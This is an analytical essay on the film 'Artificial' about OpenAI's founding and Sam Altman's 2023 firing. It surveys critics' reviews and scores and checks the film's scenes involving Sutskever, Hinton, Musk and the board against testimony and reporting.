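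Wales describes the first half of the 140-minute film as "essentially a potted history of Sutskever's career", which leaves at most about 70 minutes for the five days. The crisis must take up a good deal less than that, because the second half also has to show OpenAI growing and Sutskever losing faith in Altman. Wales would have liked more of the events of 2023, though she thought the film was long enough already and understood why it stopped where it did. She would be unlikely to want more if the crisis took up an hour. It may fill roughly the last half-hour, an estimate based on her description.

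Both descriptions fit Gohil's account of the film. She introduces it through the firing and says Guadagnino uses that period to examine the tensions inside OpenAI. But she also complains that the first half has a lot of information to establish and that the tension builds later. The five days are the climax, and Rich spends most of the film leading up to them.

### Sutskever's point of view

Garfield has top billing, but Wales and Yorke agree that the audience mostly sees events through Sutskever's eyes. He is an expert on neural networks who knows very little about people. Adams describes him as so busy with his laptop that he is the last person to notice he has tied himself to "power-mad sociopaths". Viewers see the danger well before he does, and much of the suspense comes from waiting for him to recognize it.

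Telling the story from Sutskever's point of view makes the firing the end of a friendship rather than a matter of votes and legal powers. Gohil found the trust between Sutskever and Altman more interesting than the corporate dispute, because Sutskever's loyalty holds him back even as his fear of the technology grows.

In the film, Altman is the seducer. Yorke writes that Sutskever "inadvertently made a pact with the Devil", and Adams also invokes Faust, the scholar of German legend who sells his soul. The A.V. Club compares Altman to a James Bond villain. Castillo sees the two men as an odd couple, an awkward scientist and a sociable businessman who is good at the kind of talk Sutskever can't manage.

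Critics differ on whether Altman changes. Wales saw a friendly, approachable man who slowly becomes something else. Yorke thought him the most consistent person in the film because he never pretends to be benevolent. The film's point of view may explain the difference. A viewer who trusts Altman at the start, as Sutskever does, will feel that Altman has changed, while a more suspicious viewer will think Sutskever has finally noticed what Altman was like all along.

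Before the premiere, *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Delayed to 2027 to Avoid ‘The Social Network’ Sequel* (Ruimy, 2026) compared the film's Sutskever to Eduardo Saverin, whom Garfield played in *The Social Network*. By that comparison, Garfield, as Altman, is now on the other side of much the same relationship.

Hinton and Murati are the voices of caution. Hinton thinks AGI is dangerous to chase, but also far too distant to worry about yet. Castillo says Guadagnino and Rich nevertheless emphasise that sceptics like him have a point. Hinton stays at Google when Sutskever leaves, so Sutskever loses the person best able to restrain him just as Altman takes over his career. Murati voices doubts inside OpenAI, but her role is less developed. Wales came away with no idea what either she or Brockman did at the company.

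Musk supplies most of the broad comedy. The audience at Mann's screening laughed every time he entered a room. Barinholtz plays him with what Wales calls "ridiculous facial expressions", and ScreenAnarchy compares the part to a sketch on *Saturday Night Live*, Rich's old programme. Musk is also a threat, because the scientists need money and he has plenty. Yorke calls him Altman's "insatiable patron".

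### Sunlight, music and jokes

Guadagnino makes much of his case against these people through the look and sound of the film. The California sun is often so bright that characters, mostly Altman, have to squint or shield their eyes. Castillo reads this as an attempt by Guadagnino and his cinematographer to shed light on backroom deals and emotional manipulation. The squinting also has a simpler irony, since Altman is selling a bright future.

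The editing gets faster and rougher as events do. Castillo describes sharp cuts, like those in *Challengers*, and shots in which people move at different speeds. Captions and changes in Sutskever's hairline both show the years passing, and Adams found the hairline more helpful.

Albarn's score, by contrast, is slow and mournful. To Castillo it sounds like a funeral dirge by a milder Nick Cave, the Australian singer known for his dark ballads, and it made her feel that the characters were all sitting on a bomb. The music prepares the audience for a disaster that the people at the parties don't expect.

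Those parties are both funny and frightening. Adams likens the film to *Superbad*, a 2007 comedy about teenagers trying to buy alcohol, because Guadagnino dresses the founders of OpenAI in the same hoodies and baggy shorts and has them behave about as maturely. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, was reminded of *The Wolf of Wall Street*, Martin Scorsese's film about a crooked, hard-partying stockbroker, except that this "dirtbag party boy" is in charge of humanity's future. Gohil found it strange to laugh at petty arguments among people whose decisions matter so much.

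Viewers differ on how funny the film is. The headline of Magidson (2026), in *NYFF Film Review*, calls it "Funny Yet Also Terrifying", and Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, finds it despairing but exhilarating. Yorke calls it "a straight-faced horror film", though the only reason given for its American PG-13 rating is "some strong language".

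The film is also less sensual than Guadagnino's usual work. Gohil says most of the drama happens through conversation and shifting loyalties. Adams noticed more physical contact than Gohil did, such as hugs and hands on necks, and saw it as the awkward affection of men who don't know how else to show it.

### How much it explains about AI

By most accounts, the film explains very little about the technology. The science "plays second fiddle to the human drama", in Castillo's words, and Yorke says viewers have to settle for "broad strokes" on how OpenAI built its models. She thinks the film is about AI only as much as *The Social Network* is about Facebook. Ryan is more satisfied, but with how the film explains who the people in it are and what drives them.

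The characters discuss their work in technical terms. Wales, who says she is not a tech person and doesn't use ChatGPT, failed to understand much of the dialogue, particularly in the first half, but still cared about the relationships. Mann, who had used ChatGPT the night before to write a program for scaring off a rat, was fascinated by the early debates. He called *Artificial* about the most accessible film Guadagnino has made.

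Viewers need no technical knowledge to follow the argument that matters most to the plot, which is about how soon AGI could come. They can see why a man who expects AGI within decades would be impatient with a company that does not.

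## The New York and London premieres and what critics made of the film

### Monday in New York, Sunday in London

The New York Film Festival rarely hosted world premieres until 2025, when the distributor A24 premiered Josh Safdie's *Marty Supreme* there as a surprise. The film earned nearly $200 million and an Oscar nomination for best picture. Other distributors reportedly noticed, and the 2026 festival had seven world premieres, according to Cheshire. *Marty Supreme* had also opened on Christmas Day, so Neon appears to have copied A24's successful plan from a year earlier.

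*Artificial* played on Monday 5 October in the Main Slate, the festival's principal selection. Screen Daily had reported that Guadagnino and some of the cast planned to attend, and Garfield walked the red carpet. Dennis Lim, the festival's artistic director, introduced the film. According to mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026), he told the audience that they were "already in a threshold period" and needed to understand how they had got there, which the film would show them. Rich answered questions afterwards.

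Cheshire left the hall "shaken and dazed", wishing the film could open the next day. When a friend texted him in the morning, he replied, "Brilliant. And scary."

Garfield, Borisov, Barbaro, Barinholtz and Rylance attended the London gala at the Royal Festival Hall on Sunday 11 October. Many critics had already reviewed the film by then. Garfield told Variety on the red carpet that he was "so flattered that anyone is going to see this film." He added that he was proud of it and that the shoot had been very intense, according to Geo News' *Andrew Garfield reacts to Oscar buzz for 'Artificial'* (2026). Borisov said "It's a miracle!" about the talk of Oscars.

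The audience applauded when the credits rolled. Gala audiences usually do, particularly when the cast is there, so the applause is weak evidence of how paying audiences will respond at Christmas. Mann heard laughter at his festival screening whenever Musk appeared on screen, which is probably a better sign.

### What 92 per cent means

The website Rotten Tomatoes collects reviews and publishes the percentage it classes as favourable. The day after the world premiere, its page *Artificial (2026)* gave the film 92 per cent from 12 reviews. The score was still 92 per cent on 7 October, from 13 reviews, according to *'Artificial' Reviews Are In* (Stern, 2026), a round-up for the celebrity news site Just Jared.

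In the percentage, a critic who thought the film just about worth seeing counts as much as one who thought it a masterpiece. With so few reviews, each one also has a large effect on the score. Eleven favourable reviews out of 12 and 12 out of 13 both round to 92 per cent, so on both days the site's count included only one unfavourable review. A second would have lowered the score to 85 per cent.

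The Guardian gave the film three stars out of five and called it "muddled". Rotten Tomatoes usually counts three stars as favourable, so the review probably helped the film's score there.

The 92 per cent also dates from the first two days, before the London gala and before Olga Artemyeva published the harshest of the long reviews in ScreenAnarchy. It may have changed in the two months since. The score covers only critics, and the site had no audience ratings because the film had not opened.

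Critics' own ratings give a better idea of how much they liked the film. These range from three stars in The Guardian to full marks from Bautista (2026) in *Reviews*, on the website of the podcast Contra Zoom Pod. The American entertainment sites Consequence and The A.V. Club both gave the film a B.

| Critic or publication | Date in 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 6 October | 3 out of 5 |
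| Financial Times | 6 October | 4 out of 5 |
| Consequence | By 7 October | B |
| The A.V. Club | 10 October | B |
| Mann | 18 October | 4 out of 5 |
| Bautista | 5 November | 5 out of 5 |

These are good marks, but only Bautista's is a rave.

Some of the warmest early verdicts appeared in posts on X and a Variety article on first reactions rather than in reviews. Matt Neglia of the awards site Next Best Picture and Joshua Rothkopf of the Los Angeles Times posted theirs on X. In the Variety article, Clayton Davis called *Artificial* Guadagnino's "best film in a decade", a strong claim given that the decade included *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*. Sky TG24 reported on 6 October that critics seemed unanimous in their praise, but the Guardian published a three-star review the same day.

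### Urgent, frightening and entertaining

Many admirers thought the film urgent. Neglia wrote that it "might be the most urgently relevant film of our time". In the Financial Times, Nicolas Rapold found it "compulsive viewing", partly because of its urgent story and two lead performances.

Cheshire made the fullest argument for the film's importance. He pointed out that it deals with the recent past and makes no predictions of utopia or dystopia. He thought it made a strong case that personality, ego and conflicting agendas shape how AI enters the world. If that is right, a quarrel among six directors matters even to people who have never used ChatGPT, because it affected who would control the technology. It would also explain why critics could consider the film important even though it contains so little science.

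About a month before the premiere, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Cheshire thought the worldwide discussion of that warning might make *Artificial* the most important dramatic film of 2026. Some of the film's force therefore comes from the news, and it may affect viewers less in five years.

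The description of the film as "terrifying" comes from the New York reviews. TheWrap's critic called it a "sensual, terrifying audit of our present and future apocalypse", in a review that Stern quoted four days before the London gala. Magidson used the word in a headline on 6 October, and two days later Adams called the film "terrifyingly honest". David Canfield of The Hollywood Reporter called Garfield's performance, rather than the film, "terrifyingly seductive".

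Most of these critics found the people in the film more frightening than the machines. Magidson's headline attributes a possible AI doom to "irresponsibility". Adams wrote that the founders had been "handed the godhead" with no idea what to do with it, which is close to Guadagnino's own worry that a small group has too much power. Rothkopf is a partial exception, since he compared the film's vision to that of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 thriller in which an American defence computer takes over the world.

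Most critics enjoyed the film despite its gloominess. The headline of Zacharek's review in Time calls it "hugely entertaining", and Adams found it so funny that it was almost sickening. Cheshire warned that the bursts of jargon might overwhelm some viewers, but he thought people who knew nothing about OpenAI were as likely to be absorbed by the story as those who had followed it in the news.

### The objections, and how admirers answer them

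Screen International's critic was impressed by Garfield but called the film "surprisingly toothless" and said the screenplay failed to "offer any real insight" into the people who make AI.

By "toothless", Screen International's critic seems to have meant less that Guadagnino is too kind to his subjects than that the film criticises Altman without explaining him. Few other critics found the film too kind either. In The A.V. Club, Castillo called its view of Altman's rise "unflinching" and could see why it might have bothered a company in partnership with OpenAI. Mann's review is titled "Goes for jugular but misses", which implies that the film attacks but doesn't succeed.

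Ryan, who thought the film explained its characters well, disagreed about the insight. The Hollywood Reporter called it a "rich and often entertaining primer" on how OpenAI came about, as quoted by mxdwn Movies. Viewers who have never heard of Sutskever will learn a great deal from a primer, but a trade critic who followed the firing day by day may have known most of it already. Cheshire thought well-informed viewers would be fascinated to see the characters and their conflicts brought to life, though that doesn't mean they would learn anything new.

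Critics also complained that the film was unsubtle. Consequence's reviewer called it "not steeped in subtlety". Artemyeva wrote that Guadagnino had simplified reality into black and white, and that he and Rich had made supposedly clever people stupid so that nobody could miss the message. She thought Musk was the worst example. Even Cheshire, one of the film's strongest supporters, said Barinholtz's Musk was so broad that it almost didn't work.

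Adams had the best answer to this. The review opens with a real event from the week of the premiere. A group calling itself an art collective had put up a fifty-foot bronze statue of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth, a few miles from Musk's rocket base in Texas, apparently in earnest. Adams thought *Artificial* felt true because it embraced this kind of absurdity, which implies that a subtler film would have been less accurate.

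This works as a defence of the film's Musk, since the real one is a showman, but it is less convincing for the scientists. Living in absurd times does not make intelligent people slow to understand things, so Adams does not answer that part of Artemyeva's complaint.

The Guardian's critic found some of the film "genuinely chilling" but called the whole a "tonal jumble". Adams described much the same mixture as a tightrope walk between horror and comedy, and loved it. Whether the mixture works for a viewer probably depends on how easily they can move between laughing and worrying.

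Artemyeva objected most strongly to the characters. The film attributes the dangers of AI to the moral failures of the people who built it, so those characters have to be convincing. She found very few genuine human interactions and thought the script had reduced Sutskever to a plot device whose only trait was concentration.

Other critics saw the relationships as the film's main strength. Gohil thought that ambition, fear and the desire for control made it compelling, and Yorke praised it for drawing its tension from the bonds between people in business together. The cast may account for some of the disagreement, since viewers who respond to the performances may not notice what the script leaves out. Castillo, for example, wrote that Borisov's performance had more depth than his stoic face first suggested.

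Artemyeva also suspected that the film was "predestined for almost universal praise" because it attacks something that nearly everyone fears. The poor reviews of Guadagnino's previous film, *After the Hunt*, which was also timely, don't settle whether she was right, because audiences were already divided on its subject, an accusation of sexual assault. Cheshire's remark about Coxon's warning supports her, since he was partly praising the film for its timing. But the film did not receive the almost universal praise she expected. The reviewers at The Guardian and Screen International worked in the same climate of alarm and were not won over.

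### *The Social Network* or *The Wolf of Wall Street*?

Comparisons with *The Social Network* began before the reviews. Ruimy used the title as shorthand for *Artificial* in April, after the test screening. *The Social Network*, which David Fincher directed in 2010 from a script by Aaron Sorkin, is about the founding of Facebook and the lawsuits that followed. Both films follow the rise of a technology company through a friendship that goes wrong, and both have Garfield in a leading role.

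Garfield is playing the kind of man that Fincher thought him too warm to play sixteen years ago. According to Bautista, Fincher first considered him for the role of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, but decided that the actor's "emotional access to his core humanity" was wrong for it and cast him as Eduardo Saverin instead.

Rothkopf called *Artificial* "the spiritual sequel" to Fincher's film. Artemyeva thought that Guadagnino and Rich, like Fincher and Sorkin, were trying to get past the facts anyone can look up and show how the subject changes the world. Castillo grouped both films with *Steve Jobs*, a 2015 drama about Apple's co-founder that Sorkin also wrote. She said audiences have learned from such films that a company's story is usually more complicated than the one man who becomes its public face.

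Critics who compared *Artificial* with *The Social Network* tended to find it weaker. Mann called it a "Social Network for the 20's" that "didn't quite nail it". Consequence's reviewer thought it did not surpass other true stories about Silicon Valley. Neither judgement is severe, since *The Social Network* is among the most admired American films of its decade and both critics still gave *Artificial* a good mark.

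Ryan understood why people would make the comparison but thought it missed two differences. The first is that Facebook's technology allows people to connect, while OpenAI's could, in theory, make them obsolete. Ryan is fairly certain that OpenAI is the reason he no longer has a full-time job. The second is that the directors treat their subjects differently. Ryan thought Fincher came close to revering Zuckerberg, whom he presented as human though not good, and driven by the people who looked down on him, but *Artificial* did not remind Ryan of that treatment.

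He preferred *The Wolf of Wall Street* because its hard-partying stockbroker, Jordan Belfort, seemed more like the Altman of *Artificial*, though Belfort's firm harmed only its clients.

Ryan has mixed feelings about Scorsese's *The Wolf of Wall Street*. When it came out, critics argued over whether it glamorized its swindlers. Ryan noted that the swindlers spend much of the film dancing on yachts, that the real Belfort appears in it, and that its star, Leonardo DiCaprio, made an advertisement for Belfort. He now thinks its most powerful message may be that such people get away with it. *Artificial* could carry the same message, because Altman got his job back within five days and still runs OpenAI.

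*Artificial* may also risk glamorizing its subject. It has a lot of parties, and Garfield's Altman is charming enough that Artemyeva thought viewers would want him to love them. Some may come away liking Altman more than Guadagnino intended.

Ryan's comparison suits the film's portrait of Altman. *The Social Network* is a better match for Sutskever, whose part in the story resembles Saverin's.

### London, New York and the word "acclaim"

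*Artificial* was well reviewed, but critics did not agree enough for it to be called "acclaimed". The typical review was favourable with reservations, some of them serious. Yorke admired the film but found its kind of cautionary tale tired, and said she had seen scenes like its opening too many times. Geo News wrote that the film had earned "rave reviews" in New York, and some reviews were that positive. Cheshire thought it was arguably Guadagnino's best work, and Bautista gave it full marks.

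Low expectations may also have helped. Wales, disappointed by *After the Hunt*, hoped *Artificial* would restore her faith in Guadagnino, and it did. Cheshire called it "leagues beyond" the previous film. Artemyeva also compared the two films but found many of the same flaws in both, including direction that overwhelms the story.

Later opinion has stayed mixed but respectful. In late November, Duffy (2026) wrote in *Film Review* that the film "packs a wallop" but leaves "a sour taste". Four days later, Lainey (2026) reported in *Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial is now in the top ten for Best Picture* that it had risen in the Oscar forecasts. These forecasts are guesses about how members of the American film academy will vote, and those votes depend on campaigning as well as quality.

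The Financial Times, The Guardian and Screen International had all reviewed the film by 7 October, four days before the London gala. The sharpest British criticism therefore came in the first wave of reviews, and comparing the film's reception in New York and London by the nationality of the publication would be misleading.

The reviews that followed the London screenings were somewhat kinder. Wales, Gohil and Yorke all liked the film, and Mann gave it four stars. Bloodworth and Dinneen (2026) included it in *9 best London Film Festival movies*, for the newspaper City AM. None was as hostile as Artemyeva, who reviewed the film from New York. The London reviewers were also less inclined to call it important, perhaps because they were not the first to see it and knew roughly what to expect. The main exception was Yorke, whose headline calls it "a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times".

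There are only a handful of London reviews, several of them on small independent sites. The reviews vary much more from critic to critic than between New York and London.

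## How the film compares with the documented record

Critics disagree about how accurate *Artificial* is. Wales thought its portraits "may not be accurate". Strange, who had followed OpenAI's rise for years, found the film "all too truthful" in *I Just Saw the Forbidden Sam Altman Movie* (2026). But Strange was praising its picture of how start-ups and their investors behave, which could be accurate even if the film gets events wrong.

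The table compares the film's events, as critics describe them, with testimony, emails and reporting. "Supported" means good evidence shows that an event happened much as it does in the film. "Compressed" means something like it happened, but the film shortens it, merges it with something else or leaves out important people. "Invented" means the evidence suggests it didn't happen. "Unresolved" means there is too little detail from critics about the film, or too little evidence about the real events, to judge. Some verdicts may change when the film opens.

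| Point | The film, according to critics | The record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever meets Hinton | He barges in, Hinton sends him away, and he returns moments later to correct Hinton's work | He knocked on Hinton's door and came back a week later with a clever question | Compressed |
| The 2012 sale | Google wins an auction, at $20 million (Yorke) or $44 million (ScreenAnarchy) | Google won at $44 million | Supported |
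| The Google years | An executive sees no money in AI, and Hinton puts AGI a century away | Google was already using neural networks in its products, and Hinton's estimate was much shorter | Invented |
| Sutskever leaves Google | Altman and Musk win him over by the end of 2015 | They did | Supported |
| The "Feel the AGI!" chant | Altman gets the staff to chant it (Adams) | Sutskever led it | Invented |
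| Musk's role | A comic patron who drops in to check on progress | Co-chairman, donor and recruiter who tried to take control | Compressed |
| Musk's departure | He fails to merge OpenAI with Tesla and leaves (leaked accounts) | Emails from the time support this | Supported |
| Amodei's role | He joins from Google a few months after the founding | He did, in 2016 | Supported |
| Who prepared the firing | Sutskever, almost alone | Sutskever, with Murati's evidence and three willing directors | Compressed |
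| The ground for it | Profit and speed ahead of safety, along with lying | Distrust of what Altman told the board | Compressed |
| Murati's part | A sceptic whose job is unclear (Wales) | Main source of the evidence, then interim chief executive | Unresolved |
| Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo | Critics mention "the board" | Three of the four votes | Unresolved |
| Why the board gave way | Altman's campaign and personal power (Cheshire) | The employee letter, Microsoft's offer and pressure from investors | Unresolved |

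### Toronto, Lake Tahoe and Google

Hinton described his first meeting with Sutskever in a 2024 interview with Joel Hellermark, founder of the software company Sana. Hinton was programming in his office on a Sunday when Sutskever knocked urgently. Sutskever, who had spent the summer cooking fries, said he would rather work in Hinton's lab. Hinton suggested he make an appointment, and Sutskever asked whether they could talk right away.

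Hinton gave Sutskever a paper on backpropagation, the method for working out which connections in a neural network caused an error. A week later Sutskever told him he hadn't understood it, which disappointed Hinton because the mathematics is fairly simple. Sutskever had followed the mathematics but didn't understand why the researchers hadn't passed the result to a better method for adjusting the network. This impressed Hinton, because his field had taken years to get to that question.

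Rich compresses the week into a few moments and replaces the question with a correction on the board. These changes do little harm, though they make Sutskever ruder and Hinton slower than they were in Hinton's account. The film also covers little of Sutskever's childhood. His family moved from the Soviet Union to Israel when he was five, and he lived there until he was 16. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, noticed only a passing reference to Israel, and Wales described Sutskever as "a serious Russian" after seeing the film.

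The journalist Cade Metz reconstructed the 2012 sale in *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of neural-network research. The company had no products. Hinton ran the auction by email that December from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, where he was attending an AI conference. Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu bid. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise it by at least $1 million. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google, although Baidu might well have paid more.

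The $44 million in ScreenAnarchy is therefore the real price, but the critic could have known that figure without getting it from the film. Yorke's $20 million could be one of the earlier bids or a mistake.

The sale also had a third seller, Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students. He wrote most of the code for the network that made the company worth buying. Yorke calls the sellers a "duo", so Krizhevsky may not be in the film. He and Sutskever insisted that Hinton take 40 per cent of the money, which left each of them about $13 million. Sutskever, whom the film portrays as an innocent, was therefore already rich when Altman courted him three years later.

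The Google scenes are harder to reconcile with the evidence. In a meeting that Mann describes, set in November 2014, Chris O'Dowd's executive sees no way to make money from AI. By then, Android phones had been using neural networks to recognise speech for two years, and Google had bought DeepMind for a reported $650 million. Google was not obviously holding Sutskever back either. He had just written a paper with two Google colleagues, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, on translating whole sentences with neural networks. Google Translate adopted a method descended from it in 2016.

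In the same meeting, the film's Hinton dismisses a forecast of AGI within 30 or 40 years and says it is at least a century away. The real Hinton told The New Yorker in 2015 that it would come "no sooner than 2070", about 55 years later. In 2023 he told The New York Times that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. The lower end of that range matches the forecast his character ridicules.

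Hinton did little to slow the research either. When The New Yorker asked why he carried on despite his fears about how governments would use AI, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He became a prominent public voice on the danger of losing control of AI only in 2023. Rich seems to have moved Hinton's warnings back nine years so that somebody could warn Sutskever before he met Altman. A private source might have told Rich about a real argument at Google, but the published evidence is against it.

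### OpenAI's early years

Altman and Musk did recruit Sutskever in 2015, and Google did try to keep him. OpenAI paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to a tax filing that The New York Times reported in 2018. He told the paper he had turned down offers worth several times as much. Sutskever does seem to have been the idealist critics describe, though he was well paid.

Sutskever was also less trusting than his character in the film, whom Adams describes as the last to notice what Altman is doing. In September 2017, when Musk and Altman both wanted to run a proposed for-profit OpenAI, Sutskever emailed them on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned Musk that the plan could give him absolute control of AGI. He told Altman that he and Brockman didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Sutskever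 wrote this six years before Altman's firing and stayed at the company. Musk's lawyers later filed the email in court.

The chant is the clearest case of the film changing who did what. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. They also reported that he commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that did not share human values and burned it at a company leadership retreat.

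The film has Altman lead the chant, which portrays him as a cult leader and Sutskever as one of his victims. But much of the quasi-religious feeling at OpenAI came from Sutskever, who believed in AGI more fervently than almost anybody there. If the film doesn't also show Sutskever leading the chant, which it may, it leaves out one of the strangest and most interesting things about him.

Musk had a larger and more serious role in OpenAI than the critics' descriptions suggest. Wales calls him an early investor who pops in and out, but he was a donor and never held a stake. He gave less than $45 million, by OpenAI's account. He also helped recruit its scientists, and has often said that hiring Sutskever ended his friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page.

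According to emails and an account that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk asked in 2017 for a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. When the other founders refused, he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for the research. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would prevent a conflict of interest, since Tesla was also working on AI. In the leaked version of the film's plot, he leaves after failing to merge OpenAI with Tesla. This is closer to the emails than OpenAI's 2018 explanation was.

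When Musk left, OpenAI lost one of its main sources of money, and it set up its for-profit business a year later. Because the film plays Musk for laughs, viewers can easily miss this, and Altman's turn towards profit then seems to owe more to his character than it did.

Critics say little about Amodei beyond his arrival. Yorke's account of it is right: Amodei attended the 2015 dinner where the founders discussed the plan, but stayed at Google until the following year. It is unclear whether the film covers his departure at the end of 2020, or the board's approach to him on the weekend after Altman's firing. Fortune (2025) expected viewers to search the film for corporate bias, because Amazon, the film's backer at the time, had invested heavily in Amodei's company, Anthropic. Nothing in the reviews suggests that the film favours him. Amodei rang the Nasdaq bell for Anthropic's $2 trillion stock-market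 debut on the day in November that Strange saw the film, so audiences will know him better than Rich could have expected.

### The showdown with the board

Cheshire describes a "climactic showdown" between Altman, Sutskever and the board. The directors actually fired Altman on a short video call and gave him no chance to argue. He was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race at the time. The scene could instead show the negotiations of the following days, some of which took place at OpenAI's offices. It could also merge the two events, as films often do, but that would give Altman a chance to argue that he didn't have when he was fired.

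Cheshire also writes of Altman's "fast and successful campaign" against his opponents, and Altman did run a campaign. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that he planned his return from his house in San Francisco with lawyers, former colleagues, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Lehane encouraged him to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist unflattering information about the board.

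The campaign to reinstate Altman succeeded because nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. Critics barely mention the letter, Microsoft or the share sale. If the film leaves them out, Altman wins by force of personality, which would flatter him and frighten the audience more than the truth does. Viewers would also miss that the nonprofit board could do little with its legal power without the staff's support.

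### One man against Altman

Most accounts of the film describe Sutskever as its hero. Bogen says he struggles "almost single-handedly" against a dangerous tide. Wales thought the film treated Sutskever favourably and Altman badly, and that this was "not fair or balanced". In il Giornale's *L’Ia che paura. “Artificial” illumina il suo lato buio* (2026), Guadagnino says the clash between Sutskever and Altman is central to the story.

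If a film can have only one protagonist in the campaign to remove Altman, Sutskever is the right choice. He wrote the memo against Altman and had wanted him gone for at least a year. Fortune was already describing the firing as an effort "led by Sutskever" before filming began.

Sutskever did not act alone, though. Most of the evidence in his memo came from Murati. Yorke describes the film's Murati as sceptical and a voice of reason, which suggests that she disapproves of Altman but not that she supplies the evidence against him. Wales was confused about what Murati does at the company, which makes it less likely that the film shows this and critics left it out.

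Murati's behaviour after the firing also makes a better story than the usual voice-of-reason role. She accepted Altman's job, tried to bring him back within two days, and was the first to sign the letter calling on the board to resign. She may have thought the directors had ruined a good case against him, or wanted to save the company, or both. The real Sutskever also reversed his position, for the reason he gave in court, but the film's point of view lets the audience understand his reasons much better than hers.

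The film reduces the other directors' role even more. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo cast three of the four votes to remove Altman, had their own reasons to distrust him, and held out for another day and a half after Sutskever signed the employee letter. A film about resistance to Altman could reasonably have made Toner its hero, though she would be harder to like because she told executives that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission.

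The film's Sutskever also seems more open than the real one. The A.V. Club says the character is so earnest that he can't lie. The real Sutskever kept his memo from Altman and waited for the balance of the board to change before he acted, which is not the same as lying but did require concealment.

Guadagnino has made stronger claims than his film seems to make. He told the Italian newspaper il Giornale that Sutskever discovered this technology and warned of its dangers from the start, and that Altman knew Sutskever was right but chose profit.

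Sutskever made major contributions, but no one person discovered the technology. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, the year he was born, and eight researchers at Google published the design behind ChatGPT in 2017. It is unclear when he began to warn people. Critics describe his character as a starry-eyed optimist for much of the film, which doesn't fit Guadagnino's summary either.

Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so he knew the argument before OpenAI was founded. Sutskever took part in OpenAI's move to profit-making. He and Brockman signed the March 2019 announcement of the new for-profit company, and he held a stake in it. His disagreements with Altman came later and were about other things.

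Testimony supports Sutskever as the leading figure in the firing but not the only one, and it supports his sincerity more strongly than his innocence. By concentrating on him, Guadagnino makes the case against Altman more moving but weaker, because four directors with different backgrounds who all distrust Altman are stronger evidence against him than one disillusioned friend.

### Safety against speed, or honesty

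The A.V. Club says the film takes an unkind view of a man who "bet the farm on maximizing speed over safety". In Wales's account, Altman puts profit ahead of ethics and does not share his board's concerns about the product. Il Giornale also explains the crisis as a disagreement over ethics that began when Altman moved away from OpenAI's founding principles.

OpenAI's directors said they fired Altman because they did not trust him, and WilmerHale accepted that explanation in its review. The film's emphasis is closer to what many employees and reporters believed in the first days after the firing.

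If the quarrel was about how fast AI should advance, a viewer could reasonably side with Altman. The viewer's opinion of AI hardly matters if the quarrel was about honesty, because even a board that wanted to move as fast as possible would need a chief executive who told it the truth. The film may portray Altman more favorably than the evidence supports, since a reckless visionary is more attractive than an executive who tells two colleagues different things.

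The film addresses honesty. Wales says its Altman faces accusations of lying and manipulation, and pairing him with a man who can't lie raises the subject in nearly every scene they share. But the film doesn't seem to connect honesty with safety, although some of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety reviews.

The Sutskever memo would have been difficult to film because it was a long list of small incidents. To show that somebody lied, a writer has to show what was true, what he said and who believed it, and the film would have had to do this several times, whereas an argument about the end of the world needs only one scene. But thrillers and farces regularly present conflicting stories, and Guadagnino had two hours and 20 minutes to work with.

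### How much a film may invent

Even people who object to some of the film's departures from fact accept others. According to il Giornale, Guadagnino's crew shot most of the film in studios in Turin, where they rebuilt the offices, bars and apartments and struggled to reproduce the California light. Rich had to make up most of the dialogue because nobody recorded what Altman and Sutskever said in private. The film covers 20 years in 140 minutes, so it has to leave out nearly everything that happened. Cheshire, who knew the story from the news, still thought the script felt authentic.

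The historian Robert Rosenstone made a more ambitious defence in *Visions of the Past* (1995). He argued that a historical film has to invent, and that it is useful to distinguish true invention, which fits what historians know and expresses it in a form that works on screen, from false invention, which ignores what they know. Rosenstone approved of *Glory*, about a black regiment in the American Civil War, although it portrays most of the soldiers as former slaves when most had been free men. He criticised *Mississippi Burning*, about the murder of three civil rights workers in 1964, because it makes heroes of the FBI and gives black activists only a marginal role in their own struggle.

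By that test, the meeting with Hinton is a true invention. It never happened that way, but Sutskever did impress Hinton by questioning something the experts took for granted. The chant looks like a false invention, because it contradicts the reporting about who drove OpenAI's fervour. The treatment of the board could be either. If Toner, McCauley and Murati are barely present when Altman is ousted, Rosenstone's complaint about *Mississippi Burning* applies too, though much less is at stake.

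Guadagnino has made it harder for himself to claim dramatic licence. He told il Giornale that a team of lawyers had checked every line, and that "we resisted the temptation of fiction" (in translation). Rich also promised accuracy in his note on the draft. Aaron Sorkin, by contrast, said of *The Social Network* that his fidelity was to storytelling rather than the truth, so viewers knew not to expect strict accuracy.

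The lawyers' work offers some reassurance, but only about one kind of error. Their job was to prevent lawsuits, so they would have looked for false statements that could damage a living person's reputation, which protects Altman more than it protects the audience. They would not have worried about a scene that makes Sutskever nobler than he was, or about leaving somebody out, since people can't usually sue over being left out of a film.

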